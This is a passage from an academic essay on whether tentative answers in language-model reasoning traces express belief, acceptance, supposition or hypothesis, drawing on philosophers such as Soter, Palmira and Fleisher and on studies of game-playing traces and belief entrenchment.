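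Soter argues that acceptance works as a gate. The person notices when a belief is about to affect their thinking, blocks the effect, and redirects their reasoning to fit the accepted claim. They still hold the belief, but it loses much of its influence. For example, suppose someone believes that a friend will probably be late for lunch but accepts that the friend will be on time. They arrive early, make no backup plans, and avoid thinking about the times the friend was late before.

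Acceptance of this kind takes effort and is a pattern of mental acts over time rather than a single decision, so it should fail when people are distracted. Soter's evidence comes from research on emotion. People who keep a straight face while disgusted still feel the disgust, and holding back the expression interferes with other demanding tasks. Soter proposes that the same mechanisms act on beliefs, which is plausible but relies on an analogy between emotions and beliefs.

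The gate can also block the effects of uncertainty, which makes it easier to apply to line 3. The invented model from the discussion of guessing assigns a probability of 45% to the answer 50 and 30% to the answer 40. Such doubt would normally lead to hedging and further checking. If the model accepted 50 in Soter's sense, the gate would block these effects while the model moved on to the next part of the task. The doubt might still be detectable in the model's activations, and the trace might return to the question whenever the gate failed.

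The text alone would not show whether a tentative answer is accepted or believed. Soter points out that someone who completely succeeded in accepting a claim could reason and act exactly like someone who believed it. The difference would lie in the work needed to keep this up, and an experimenter would have to look for that work inside the model.

### Deadlines and penalties

If a model accepts an answer for the purposes of a task, there should be a gap between the answer it uses in the task and its confidence in that answer without the task's pressures. The answer it uses should also change with the stakes or the budget, even when the evidence stays the same.

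Suppose that the model has almost reached its length limit after line 3, and that an unfinished response scores nothing. It has a good practical reason to settle on 50, as did Staffel's logic student when she ran out of time. Now suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and a blank scores zero. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

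p − c(1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With p at 45%, the model should answer if there is no penalty, and it should still answer if a mistake costs half a point, because the threshold is then about 33%. If a mistake costs a full point, the threshold is 50% and the model should leave the answer blank. The evidence about multiples of 2 and 3 is the same under all three rules.

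An experimenter could keep lines 1 to 3 fixed, change only the stated limit or penalty, and see whether the model submits 50, builds on it or keeps checking. In a separate run with the same three lines, the experimenter could set the original scoring aside and ask the model to bet on the answer, as in Bratman's example. Soter remarks that it would be very odd to believe that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays. Likewise, if the model believes that the answer is 50, it should be ready to rely on 50 under any of the rules. If it accepts 50 without believing it, its use of 50 should change with the rules while the odds it gives stay much the same.

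The text has to stay fixed because a longer budget also gives the model time to find new evidence. A model that ends with 50 under a short limit and 40 under a long one may have changed its answer only because it had time to notice the overlap. The bet also matters because Scalena and colleagues record confidence with the same prompt they use to get the final answer, so their measure isn't taken outside the task.

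A clear result from the experiment would separate acceptance from the sort of belief that people rely on across contexts, but it might not separate it from belief in the sense of a best guess. On Dorst and Mandelkern's account of guessing, the best guess depends on how much the guesser values being specific, and a deadline could change how much they value it.

### What the model thinks of its opponent and what it does

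Unlike the experiments described so far, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measures a model's opinion and its decision separately, as the model plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

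The model was a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It played fifty games of thirty rounds against each of five fixed opponents and had to work out their strategies from the last ten rounds. The prompt gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, which strategy the opponent was following and whether to cooperate or defect. They read the model's probability for each option. The table gives the results at the end of the trace and the median point at which the model's estimate of the opponent settled.

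| Opponent | Correctly identified | Probability of the best action | Estimate settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 83% | 40% of the trace |
| Always defects | 96% | 94% | 29% |
| Chooses at random | 26% | 87% | 67% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects ("grim") | 21% | 88% | 82% |
| Copies the model's last move ("tit-for-tat") | 51% | 35% | 88% |

The choice of action settled much later, at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. Against all five opponents, changes in the estimate of the opponent predicted later changes in the choice better than changes in the choice predicted later changes in the estimate. This suggests that the model usually worked out whom it was playing and then chose its action on that basis, as one would expect if its choices rested on beliefs.

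One round against tit-for-tat shows the link. The model's probability for tit-for-tat stayed near 100% from about the 50th sentence of the trace to the 67th, where the model brought up an old defection of its own. By the 75th sentence that probability had fallen almost to zero, and the probability of defecting had begun to rise. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in the trace.

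The beliefs and goals in Paglieri's account are enough to explain the results against the random opponent, although these look more like acceptance. The model identified this opponent only 26% of the time, barely better than chance with five options, but gave the best action a probability of 87%. Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain this more simply by noting that defecting is a safe response when one is unsure about the opponent. It is also the best response to random play. A player can defect because it is safe, without using any particular view of the opponent as a premise. The results against the grim opponent don't require acceptance either. Its early moves look the same as those of an opponent who always cooperates, and once the model has defected, the best response is to go on defecting, whether or not the model has identified the strategy.

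Acceptance would look different, and the payoffs make it possible to say how. Suppose that both players have been defecting and the model is unsure whether it faces tit-for-tat or an opponent who always defects. It could cooperate for two rounds and carry on only if the opponent joined in. Against tit-for-tat, it would get nothing in the first round and 3 points in each later one, an expected 7 points in all, compared with 3.33 for defecting throughout. Against the opponent who always defects, it would lose an expected 1.7 points by trying. If q is the probability of tit-for-tat, the attempt is worthwhile when

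3.67q > 1.7(1 − q),

or when q is above about 32%. A player who gave tit-for-tat only a 40% chance would therefore have a good practical reason to proceed as if that were the opponent. A trace that planned on tit-for-tat while the model's probability for it stayed at 40% would be good evidence of acceptance.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues report a different pattern. As mutual defections built up in games against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly judged that its opponent always defects, and it became more likely to defect too. Its choices followed its judgement of the opponent even when that judgement was wrong.

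This counts against acceptance in these games, but not decisively. Both questions came directly after the model's reasoning about the game, so the question about the opponent was not asked outside the task. If the model had adopted a view of its opponent as a working premise, it might have repeated that premise when asked who the opponent was. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also kept the payoffs the same throughout.

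They also looked for ideas that the model didn't write down, using the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's activations which words it is poised to produce. Words such as "exploit" and "exploitation" often appeared in these readings, and in 73.9% of rounds they did so without ever appearing in the trace. These readings don't clearly support Soter's account, which predicts states that are present but held back, because a word like "exploit" is not yet a belief about the opponent, and a concept can go unmentioned without anything blocking its effects. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest that such unspoken concepts inform the model's reasoning, whereas a gate would keep them from doing so.

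### Does acceptance need a will?

The standard accounts treat acceptance as voluntary, and several describe it as a conscious act. Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, distinguishes belief, acceptance, supposition and related attitudes by their connection to the will, their link to truth and their rational basis. If a language model has no will, it seems unable to accept anything.

One reply is that the will matters here because it lets people adopt premises for practical reasons, so it may be enough that a model's premises vary sensibly with the stakes. But a spreadsheet can also use the top of every range when somebody ticks a box marked "cautious", and the person, not the spreadsheet, accepts the high figures. Similarly, if training gave no reward for unfinished responses, a model may have acquired a habit of giving an answer when the limit is near. Paglieri describes a driver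 who sets out for a restaurant and finds that they have been driving home. The driver did not accept that home was the destination, because an automatic routine had taken over and reasons played no part in it.

Giving the model unfamiliar stakes would help to distinguish a policy from a habit. The experimenter could tell it that an organizer will print one badge for each number in the count, and that running short would be far worse than having badges left over. The invented model assigns a probability of 45% to the answer 50 and 10% to the answer 60. If it planned for 60 badges but still bet on 50 as the answer, it would be reasoning as Bratman's planner does, in a situation that its training probably didn't cover.

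This would not show that the model had made a conscious choice, so anyone who follows Cohen closely could still deny that it accepted anything. Paglieri's version demands less, since people can have a conditional disposition without being aware of it. Soter's version is the hardest to apply, because it requires continuing effort to control one's beliefs, and varying the stakes would not reveal that effort. The objection therefore succeeds against applying Cohen's and Soter's accounts to a model, unless someone can show that the model makes such a choice or effort. It does not rule out acceptance as a disposition to use a premise under certain practical conditions.

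### A change of policy

If the tentative answer of 50 in line 3 expresses acceptance, replacing it with 40 is a change of policy. The replacement can still meet the four conditions for a change of mind, because using 50 as the answer is a stance on how to proceed and is incompatible with using 40 in the same place. It resembles backing out of the deal in Dennett's boat story, where the buyer changes their mind about what to do.

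The policy can change while the opinion stays the same. If Bratman's planner inherited a large sum, they could stop assuming the highest costs without revising their estimate of what the work will cost. Similarly, a model that had settled on 50 because of a deadline could reopen the question when the deadline moved and still give 50 a probability of 45%.

In the example trace, the model changes its answer because of evidence. The overlap between the lists shows that 50 is wrong, so a model that gave 50 a probability of 45% should become less confident in it as well as stop using it. The written move from 50 to 40 records the change of policy, but an experimenter would have to measure the model's confidence before and after line 4 to find out whether its opinion had changed too.

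## Is it a supposition made for the sake of argument?

Someone who accepts 50 for the purposes of a task goes on to use it, while someone who supposes that the answer is 50 may expect to discard it a few lines later. If line 3 had read "Suppose it is 50", the trace would have mentioned an answer without putting it forward, and the 40 would not have replaced anything.

### What supposing involves

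Levi (1996), in *For the Sake of the Argument*, holds that anyone with a clear "sense of reality" distinguishes what they fully believe from what they suppose for the sake of the argument. They can base further judgements on either. A pupil who supposes that the answer is 50 will judge that 10 numbers are left over, just as a pupil who believes it will, but the pupil who only supposes it makes that judgement only within the argument.

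Swanson's *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition* describes what it calls the standard analysis, on which a person who supposes something adds it temporarily to what they accept and reasons as they would if they believed it. "Accept" is Robert Stalnaker's term for treating something as true for any reason, so it is broader than Bratman's notion and covers both belief and supposition. In a passage Swanson quotes, Stalnaker says that a speaker who supposes something, unlike one who asserts it, intends to add it only for a while and does not present it as something they believe. So being false is not a fault in a supposition.

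People can also suppose things at will and without evidence. In Sanders's example, Sue is thinking about a holiday. She supposes that she goes to Indonesia and concludes that she would surf, then supposes that she goes to Japan and concludes that she would eat sushi. She could do this while certain that she was going to neither. Sanders thinks some suppositions have no reasons behind them, and that this need not be irrational.

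### Opening and closing the argument

Logicians have exact rules for ending a supposition. According to Hazen and Pelletier, Jan Łukasiewicz pointed out in his 1926 seminars that mathematicians do not construct their proofs from axioms, as was done in the logical systems of the time. Stanisław Jaśkowski responded with a system, published in 1934, in which one can make a supposition and derive consequences from it. Gerhard Gentzen independently published another the same year. Both systems are now called natural deduction.

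As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) explains, Jaśkowski drew a box around each supposition and everything that depended on it. The box marks the supposition's scope. Here is an argument about the running example, again a constructed one:

- (a) Suppose that 50 of the 60 numbers are divisible by 2 or 3.
- (b) Then 10 are divisible by neither.
- (c) But every block of six has two numbers divisible by neither (1 and 5 in the first block), and ten blocks make 20.
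- (d) The number divisible by neither cannot be both 10 and 20.
- (e) So the answer is not 50.

Lines (a) to (d) are inside the box and (e) is outside it. In moving to (e), the reasoner discharges the supposition, meaning the conclusion no longer depends on it. This argument is a reductio, in which two contradictory lines in a box allow the reasoner to close the box and deny the supposition. In a conditional proof, the other basic form, the reasoner could close the box after (b) and write "If the answer is 50, then 10 numbers are divisible by neither", which is true even though the answer is not 50.

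Once a box is closed, no line inside it can justify a line outside, so the 10 in line (b) is of no further use. The reductio alone shows only that 50 is wrong. The 20 in line (c) never depended on the supposition, so a careful prover would work it out before opening the box and could then subtract it from 60 to get 40.

A line inside a scope can use anything established outside it, but a result can leave the scope only in discharged form. *Generative Logic* (2025) describes a computer program that enforces this rule. When an inner scope reaches its goal, the program passes the result outward without the assumption and deletes the scope with everything derived in it. A language model deletes nothing, so line (a) can still influence what it writes after line (e). Whether 50 stays within its scope depends on how the model processes the text.

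### Supposing p and believing "if p, then q"

Carter, in *A Suppositional Theory of Conditionals*, observes that "Suppose p. Then q" and "If p, then q" are different ways to communicate the same information. But supposing p differs from believing the conditional. The supposition comes first and ends with the argument, while the belief can last for years, even in someone who firmly believes that p is false. Plumer, in *Can literary fiction be suppositional reasoning?*, discusses someone who supposes that Lucy is a feminist philosopher, notes that some feminists would then be philosophers, and so comes to know that if Lucy is a feminist philosopher, some feminists are philosophers. They can do this while believing that Lucy is not a feminist philosopher.

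Philosophers disagree about whether supposition guides our conditional judgements or those judgements guide supposition. *Non-propositionalism and the Suppositional Rule* (Beevers 2022) discusses a rule, named by Timothy Williamson, that our attitude to "if p, then q" should be our attitude to q on the supposition of p. *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro* (Nolan 2022) develops the opposite view, that we use conditional judgements we have already made to work out what follows from a supposition. On either view, a model that went from (a) to (b) could keep the conditional after dropping the 50.

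Probabilities make the difference clearer. Eva, Shear and Fitelson, in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish suppositions in the indicative mood ("suppose it is") from those in the subjunctive ("suppose it were"). In the indicative, one judges everything else as one would on learning that the supposition was true. The usual formula is

P(q given p) = P(p and q) / P(p).

Let p be "the answer is 50" and q be "10 numbers are divisible by neither". The invented model from the discussion of guessing gives p a probability of 45%. Since p and q are either both true or both false, q also has a probability of 45%. If we suppose p, the probability of q is P(p and q) / P(p) = 0.45 / 0.45, or 100%. P(p) is still 45%, because supposing something isn't evidence for it.

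| Possible answer | Before supposing | Within "Suppose it is 50" | Supposition dropped without result | After a reductio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 0% | 15% | 27% |
| 40 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 55% |
| 50 | 45% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 60 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 18% |

The last column assumes that the model learns only that 50 is wrong and overlooks what line (c) implies about 40. The change in the probability of 50 comes from the contradiction.

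As Eva and colleagues note, the formula applies only when P(p) is above zero, which is a problem for mathematics. A teacher who is certain that the answer is 40 can still suppose that it is 50 to show a pupil what goes wrong, but the formula would then require dividing by zero. Subjunctive supposition doesn't solve the problem. When we suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, we can consider the most similar possible world in which he didn't, and conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. But there is no possible world in which 50 of the numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 2 or 3. The box is the better model of the teacher's argument because its rules concern only what follows from what.

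### "Suppose", "let's say" and "so"

The wording of a trace is weak evidence of whether an answer is a supposition. Sanders points out that "I suppose that is true" can signal agreement. "Let's say 50" can introduce an argument, or it can settle on a figure, as when two people agree a price. A supposition can also come without any label. A mathematician might write "The answer is 50. Then only 10 are left, which is absurd", and nobody would take the first sentence as a claim.

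In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) sort the steps of reasoning traces by their role. An "Assumption" is a premise that is marked as not necessarily true and that later steps depend on. A "Conclusion" is an intermediate or final answer that the model asserts. In 31 hand-labelled traces, pairs of annotators agreed closely on the roles, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Readers can evidently tell how a trace presents a step, but their agreement doesn't show whether the model treats the step that way.

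A probe that found "the answer is 50" in the activations also wouldn't show whether the model believes it or only supposes it. As Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same proposition could be the content of a belief, a goal or a supposition.

Still, "So the answer is 50" in line 3 is hard to read as a supposition, because "so" marks a conclusion, whereas a supposition opens an argument. The trace also contains no inference from the claim that the answer is 50. Line 4 is an objection to how the model reached the number, which would be odd if the number were merely supposed.

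Another sign comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Swanson notes that one can easily suppose it. Similarly, "Suppose the answer is 50 and I don't believe it" is a good start to an argument about losing marks, but "So the answer is 50, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd.

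Models are sensitive to a related difference, between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether it made sense for a speaker to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version the speaker sincerely asserted all of this. In another she read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added the second as her own comment. Reading aloud raised the models' acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence the rises were 6 and 15. Zheng and colleagues did not test suppositions, and the models' traces suggested they were applying a remembered rule about Moore's paradox rather than working out what the speaker believed. So a model may judge other people's assertions correctly without reliably marking its own suppositions.

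The supposition reading is more plausible if the model is supposing a premise behind the answer rather than the answer itself. If the trace had said "Ignoring any overlap, 30 + 20 = 50", the supposition would be that no number is in both lists, and 50 would be a conclusion drawn under that supposition. The model would then be endorsing the conditional "If the lists don't overlap, the answer is 50", which is true and which line 4 doesn't contradict. But the example trace contains no such phrase, and a reasoner who has overlooked the overlap is not supposing that there is none.

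### The scope test

If a tentative answer is only a supposition, it should have no influence outside its scope. A model cut off just after "Suppose it is 50" and made to answer should not answer 50 unless it has other grounds for it. The invented model does, because 50 was already its best guess. A better test would use a number the model does not favour. If it is made to answer after "Suppose it is 60", it should still answer 50.

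Nobody appears to have run this test on tentative answers. An experimenter could take traces in which the model supposes a value for the answer, and force it to answer just before the supposition, just after it, and again once the supposition is discharged. The first two answers should match, but the third may differ because a reductio can rule an answer out.

The test would need two controls. The "Therefore" in the forced-answer prompt may lead the model to continue from the latest premise, and, as in the interruption test, the model may just repeat a number from the text. One control would therefore replace the supposition with a sentence that mentions 60 without supposing anything, such as "There are 60 numbers in the range." If "Suppose it is 60" made 60 a more likely forced answer than this sentence did, the supposition itself would be affecting the answer. The other control would replace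 it with "So the answer is 60", to test whether the model treats an asserted answer differently from a supposed one.

A model could pass by ignoring the supposition, so the experimenter should also check that the supposition affects answers that depend on it. After "Suppose it is 60", the experimenter could ask in one run how many numbers would be divisible by neither on that supposition, and in another run how many really are. A model that was supposing 60 should answer 0 to the first question, and should answer the second as it would have without the supposition.

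Related experiments suggest that the result is hard to predict. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) tested models on puzzles about people who either tell the truth or lie. A solver typically supposes that one speaker is truthful and sees what follows. The stronger models of the time struggled mainly with deductions from statements that might be false. Models have since improved so much that this finding is mostly of historical interest.

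Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, evaluated 24 models on tasks that included writing and checking natural-deduction proofs. Models often wrote steps that they rejected when given the same inference in isolation. If errors of scope follow this pattern, a model could correctly explain that nothing may leave a closed box and then use the supposed 50 outside it in its own trace. A quiz about the rules would not reveal this error, so the test has to use traces.

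*ProofCompass* (2025) describes a theorem-proving system that tries to prevent such leaks. A language model checks candidate lemmas, the smaller results used in a proof. If the proof temporarily assumes "not A" to reach a contradiction, the model is instructed to reject any lemma that states "not A" as a fact. The instruction shows that the error is possible, but not how common it is.

The wording of a trace may also mislead readers. Lee and colleagues found that the relations readers see between steps do not match the causal dependencies that researchers measure inside the model, so a supposition that the text has plainly discharged might still affect what the model writes. But they also found that most erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces play no part in deriving the final answer, so a false line can stay in the text without affecting that answer.

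### Dropping the 50, or keeping it

Dropping a supposition is not a change of mind. It fails the first condition, because someone who has only supposed that the answer is 50 has taken no stance on whether it is. Stalnaker (1984) similarly says of acceptance in general that a person may accept something in one context and reject it in another, and "need not change his mind" in moving between them.

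A successful reductio may confirm what the reasoner already thought. For example, a pupil may be fairly sure that the answer is 40 when a friend has got 50. The pupil supposes that the friend is right, finds a contradiction, and writes down 40 with more confidence than before. A list of the answers in the pupil's working could show 50 followed by 40, which would look like a correction, even though the pupil would have said 40 if forced to answer at any point.

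A reductio can also change someone's mind, if they believed the supposition when they made it. If the pupil had believed the answer was 50 and set out its consequences to convince the friend, the contradiction would have ended the belief as well as the argument. This would be a change of mind because the pupil already held the belief before writing "suppose".

The harder case is a supposition that becomes the final answer. A trace might contain "Suppose it is 50. Then 10 are divisible by neither", continue for a page, and end with "The answer is 50", without discharging the supposition. In a formal proof this is an error, because the last line still depends on the supposition. In a reasoning trace, it could have come about in several ways.

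The model may have found independent support for the number it supposed. If it had supposed 40, worked out that 20 numbers should be left over, and then counted 20 in the blocks of six, it could discard the supposition and argue from the count to the answer. It may instead have run out of room and accepted 50 for the purposes of the task because it had to submit something. Or it may have lost track of 50 being an assumption. An experimenter could look for this by changing the supposed number to 47 and letting the model continue. If the final answer became 47 with nothing else in the trace to support it, the model would have carried the supposition into its answer as if it were established.

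In all of these cases the attitude to the number changes but the number stays the same, so a list of the trace's answers would not show the change. If the model had no earlier view, it has made up its mind, well or badly. If it favoured 40 before the supposition and ended with 50 only because it lost track, its new stance is incompatible with its old one, but it did not adopt the new stance for a reason or by reconsidering. That is closer to Woodard's jumping than to a change of mind.

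## Is it a hypothesis under test?

People often favour an answer before they are ready to believe it. They write it down because it looks promising, then try to find out whether it is right. Suppose that the example trace had continued from the sum like this:

"50 looks right. Let me test the method on 1 to 6. It gives 3 + 2 = 5, but only four numbers qualify: 2, 3, 4 and 6."

This reading avoids Friedman's objection to the belief reading, because favouring an answer doesn't close the question. It also explains why the model checks 50 and not some other number.

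### Palmira on leaning towards an answer

Palmira (2019), in *How to Solve the Puzzle of Peer Disagreement*, describes an inquirer who starts out neutral, gathers some evidence, and comes to lean towards one answer. The inquirer now regards that answer as the most promising way to close the question, but the question is still open. Palmira calls this attitude "hypothesis". An inquirer who has it goes on to check, for example, whether the evidence favours that answer and whether the answer fits with other things they accept. Staffel compares hypothesis with the transitional attitudes of unfinished reasoning.

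Like someone with a hypothesis, someone who suspends judgement is still inquiring, but they don't favour any answer. If the model were neutral between 30, 40, 50 and 60, it would have no more reason to test 50 than to test 40. Palmira (2020), in *Inquiry and the doxastic attitudes*, holds that belief closes the question and that a believer is disposed to assert the answer, while someone with a hypothesis is disposed only to conjecture it. Palmira adds that such a person would realistically say "I conjecture" or call the answer the best shot. By this standard, "50 looks right" expresses a hypothesis better than "So the answer is 50".

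A hypothesis is harder to separate from a degree of belief. Palmira argues that people can close a question by settling on a degree. If the evidence gives a 70% chance that Alice will eat cheese for lunch, someone can become 70% confident that she will and stop inquiring. Likewise, the invented model could give 50 a 45% chance while still pursuing it, or after settling for "quite possibly 50" and stopping. So a degree of confidence is not enough for a hypothesis. But a sceptic could still say that a hypothesis is just moderate confidence plus an open question and a plan for what to check.

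A hypothesis differs more clearly from acceptance. In *Rational Hypothesis* (2023), Palmira points out that people can accept a claim at will, even while leaning towards thinking it false, as Soter's lawyer does, but they can't adopt a hypothesis at will or have one without leaning towards it.

### When a false hypothesis is a good one

Under the norm in Palmira's 2019 paper, a person may hold a hypothesis when doing so enables reliable progress with the inquiry. Under the stricter norm in the 2023 paper, a hypothesis is rational if it comes from the best feasible way of forming attitudes that promote the best feasible steps towards settling the question. How the person arrived at the hypothesis therefore matters as well as what it leads to. In one example, Lucy and Luke each arrive at the hypothesis that will do most for their inquiry. Lucy is sensitive to how promising an answer is, while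 Luke goes by how pretty the graphs in the papers are. Luke is lucky, and Palmira does not count his hypothesis as competent.

In the new version of the trace, the answer 50 is false but does well by this standard. It came from a sensible sum, and testing it exposed the double count. If the model had picked 50 because it is a round number, the same test would have been just as useful, but the model would have been in Luke's position.

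Palmira also holds that support from the evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rational hypothesis. The main example is Sophie, a philosopher with a view that about half of her colleagues reject. Her evidence may not justify believing it, but Palmira argues that she can rationally keep it as a hypothesis. Palmira cites research in which people reason more efficiently about views they hold than about views they merely consider. Groups with real disagreements also outperform groups in which someone plays devil's advocate. And once a research project has enough people, the next researcher may contribute more by joining a rival project that is less likely to succeed.

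Most of these benefits depend on having other inquirers, so they give a lone model little reason to favour an answer against the evidence. Palmira accepts that defending one's own view can involve confirmation bias, but notes that people in groups with differing views respond to compelling counterarguments. In a single trace, the model has to produce the counterarguments itself.

### A duty to double-check

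In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* (2024), Palmira holds that checking is sometimes a duty. In one example, Andrea works out in her head that her dinner cost $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that probably makes her arithmetic unreliable. The pill has had no effect, but she can't tell. The source's information is called higher-order evidence because it concerns how well she handled her evidence, not the prices themselves.

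Palmira argues that strong evidence of this kind obliges the person who has it to double-check. She could use a calculator, ask the manager, or get tested for the pill's effects. While she ought to check, she should not treat the question as settled. But anyone entitled to keep a belief is entitled to treat the question as settled, so she is not entitled to keep hers.

Palmira (2025) argues in *The rational inquirer* that when two people who are equally well placed to judge disagree, both ought to double-check, but each may keep their own answer as a hypothesis. So if a user told the model that an equally good solver had got 40, the model ought to check its sum but could still favour 50 in the meantime.

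Nothing like this happens in the example trace before the model finds the overlap, so the duty does not explain why the model kept working. Falbo, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, objects that whether to inquire further is mainly a practical question, even when someone has higher-order evidence. That seems right at least for routine checks. Whether another check is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much longer the check would make the trace.

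### Fleisher on endorsement

Researchers often commit more strongly to a theory than a hypothesis requires. Fleisher (2018), in *Rational Endorsement*, gives the example of Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think that its bright colours warn predators that it is toxic. Ellie thinks they are probably right, but she takes up the rival theory that the moths use their colours to signal to each other, because few people are working on it. She defends the theory in print, sometimes asserts it, and plans her research around it. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

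Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. People who endorse a theory are disposed to assert it within their field and feel obliged to defend it. They reason from it, build a research programme on it and stay committed to it despite objections. They can't endorse a theory they know is false, and their aim is to promote healthy inquiry. Fleisher argues that reasons to do with promoting inquiry can make endorsement rational even when the theory is more likely false than true. In response to the worry that Ellie's assertions are insincere, *A Defense of Endorsement* argues that endorsement can be sincere because it isn't deceptive.

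Ellie leans towards the other theory, so she doesn't have a hypothesis in Palmira's sense. Endorsement also applies only within a field of research, whereas people can form hypotheses about anything, such as where they left their keys.

The unhedged "So the answer is 50" sounds more like endorsement than hypothesis, because endorsers assert things, but little else in the trace resembles endorsement. The model drops 50 at the first objection, whereas a committed advocate would try to answer the objection, and no community of inquirers would benefit from having someone defend 50. Endorsement would make more sense if many copies of a model were working on an unsolved problem and one of them pursued an unpopular approach.

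### What makes a check a test

The check on 1 to 6 tests the answer 50 by testing the method that produced it. That range has three multiples of 2 (2, 4 and 6) and two multiples of 3 (3 and 6), so the method gives 5. But the method counts 6 twice, and only four numbers qualify. The pattern repeats every six numbers, and there are ten blocks of six from 1 to 60, so 50 would require five qualifying numbers in each block. Each block has four, so the correct answer is 40.

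This was a test only if it could have come out against 50, and was more likely to do so if 50 was wrong. The reasoner must also have been ready to keep 50 if five numbers qualified and to give it up if only four did. Palmira's defence of double-checking relies on something like the first requirement. In similar situations where the pill has affected Andrea's arithmetic, double-checking would show her that the bill isn't $45.

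A check on the numbers 1 to 5 would look equally diligent, but it could not have revealed the double count, because the first number to appear in both lists is 6. The method gives 2 + 1 = 3, and three numbers qualify (2, 3 and 4), so the check would seem to confirm 50. Adding 30 and 20 again could not have revealed the double count either, although it might have caught a slip in the addition.

How much a passed check should raise confidence depends on how easily a wrong answer would have passed. Suppose that a right answer always passes and a wrong one passes with probability f. If the model's confidence was p before the check, its confidence after a pass should be

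p / (p + f(1 − p)).

The invented model starts with 45% confidence in its answer. A pass should raise that to 89% if f, the chance that a wrong answer passes the check, is 0.1, and to 62% if f is 0.5. If f is 1, its confidence should stay at 45% however often it repeats the check. Palmira suggests that each time Andrea checks and gets the same answer, she gains evidence that she is reliable about bills. That is plausible if she uses a calculator or asks the manager, but adding 30 and 20 ten times gives no evidence about the overlap.

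The text of a trace can show whether a check could have exposed a particular mistake. It tells us less about whether the model would have responded to a failed check. An experimenter could test this by inserting a failed check into a trace and seeing whether the model gives up its answer.

### Predicting the next change

If a check is a real test, a reasoner with sensible degrees of confidence can't predict which way it will move them on average. With f at 0.5, the invented model has a 72.5% chance of seeing 50 pass, which would take its confidence to about 62%. It has a 27.5% chance of seeing 50 fail, which would take it to zero. The average is

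0.725 × 0.62 + 0.275 × 0 ≈ 0.45,

which is where it started. This is the martingale property: the expected value of a later belief equals the present belief. Anyone who expects to be surer of 50 after checking already has a reason to be surer of it now.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to study how models reason. A second language model read the reasoning and scored the confidence it expressed in a claim, from 0 to 1, at successive steps. The researchers call these scores "beliefs" but take no position on whether models have beliefs. They then fitted a straight line,

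Δb = β₁ × b + β₀ + ε,

where b is the earlier score, Δb is the change to the later one, β₀ is a constant and ε is the error. The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. If it is positive, the model tends to become surer of claims it already favours and more doubtful of claims it already doubts, a pattern they call belief entrenchment.

For example, if four scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 change by −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03, the slope is 0.1. If they change by +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 instead, the changes are larger but the slope is zero, because the earlier scores don't linearly predict them.

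He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. They used three versions of the instructions, which gave 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The slope was positive in 51 of them and significantly positive in 48. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. A slope of 0.103 means that the expected change per step is about 0.08 higher for a claim scored 0.9 than for one scored 0.1. Asking the models to think critically made almost no difference on average.

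In forecasting, predictions also tended to be less accurate when the slope was further from zero. An opponent might help with forecasts, since no slope differed significantly from zero when a model debated a copy of itself about one, but many of the debates about papers still showed entrenchment.

This is evidence that, in these areas, the models often did not treat their own reasoning as a test. It is much weaker evidence about any single trace, because a slope describes a pattern across many questions. If a model becomes surer of 50 in one trace, it may have run a good check that 50 passed. The scores also depend on wording, so a model that begins cautiously and ends firmly would have a positive slope even if it had weighed everything fairly. None of these subjects has a check as quick and decisive as counting from 1 to 6. DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the six trained as a reasoning model,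 and current models are far more capable than all of them.

### Finding a fault and repeating it

A model can also learn that its answer is wrong and fail to correct it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but people are tempted to say 10. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer, and could not copy a published question.

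Each model wrote four questions per session, and other language models marked them. The model then learned which questions had failed, explained why, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, so the models replaced about 27% of the failed questions with valid ones.

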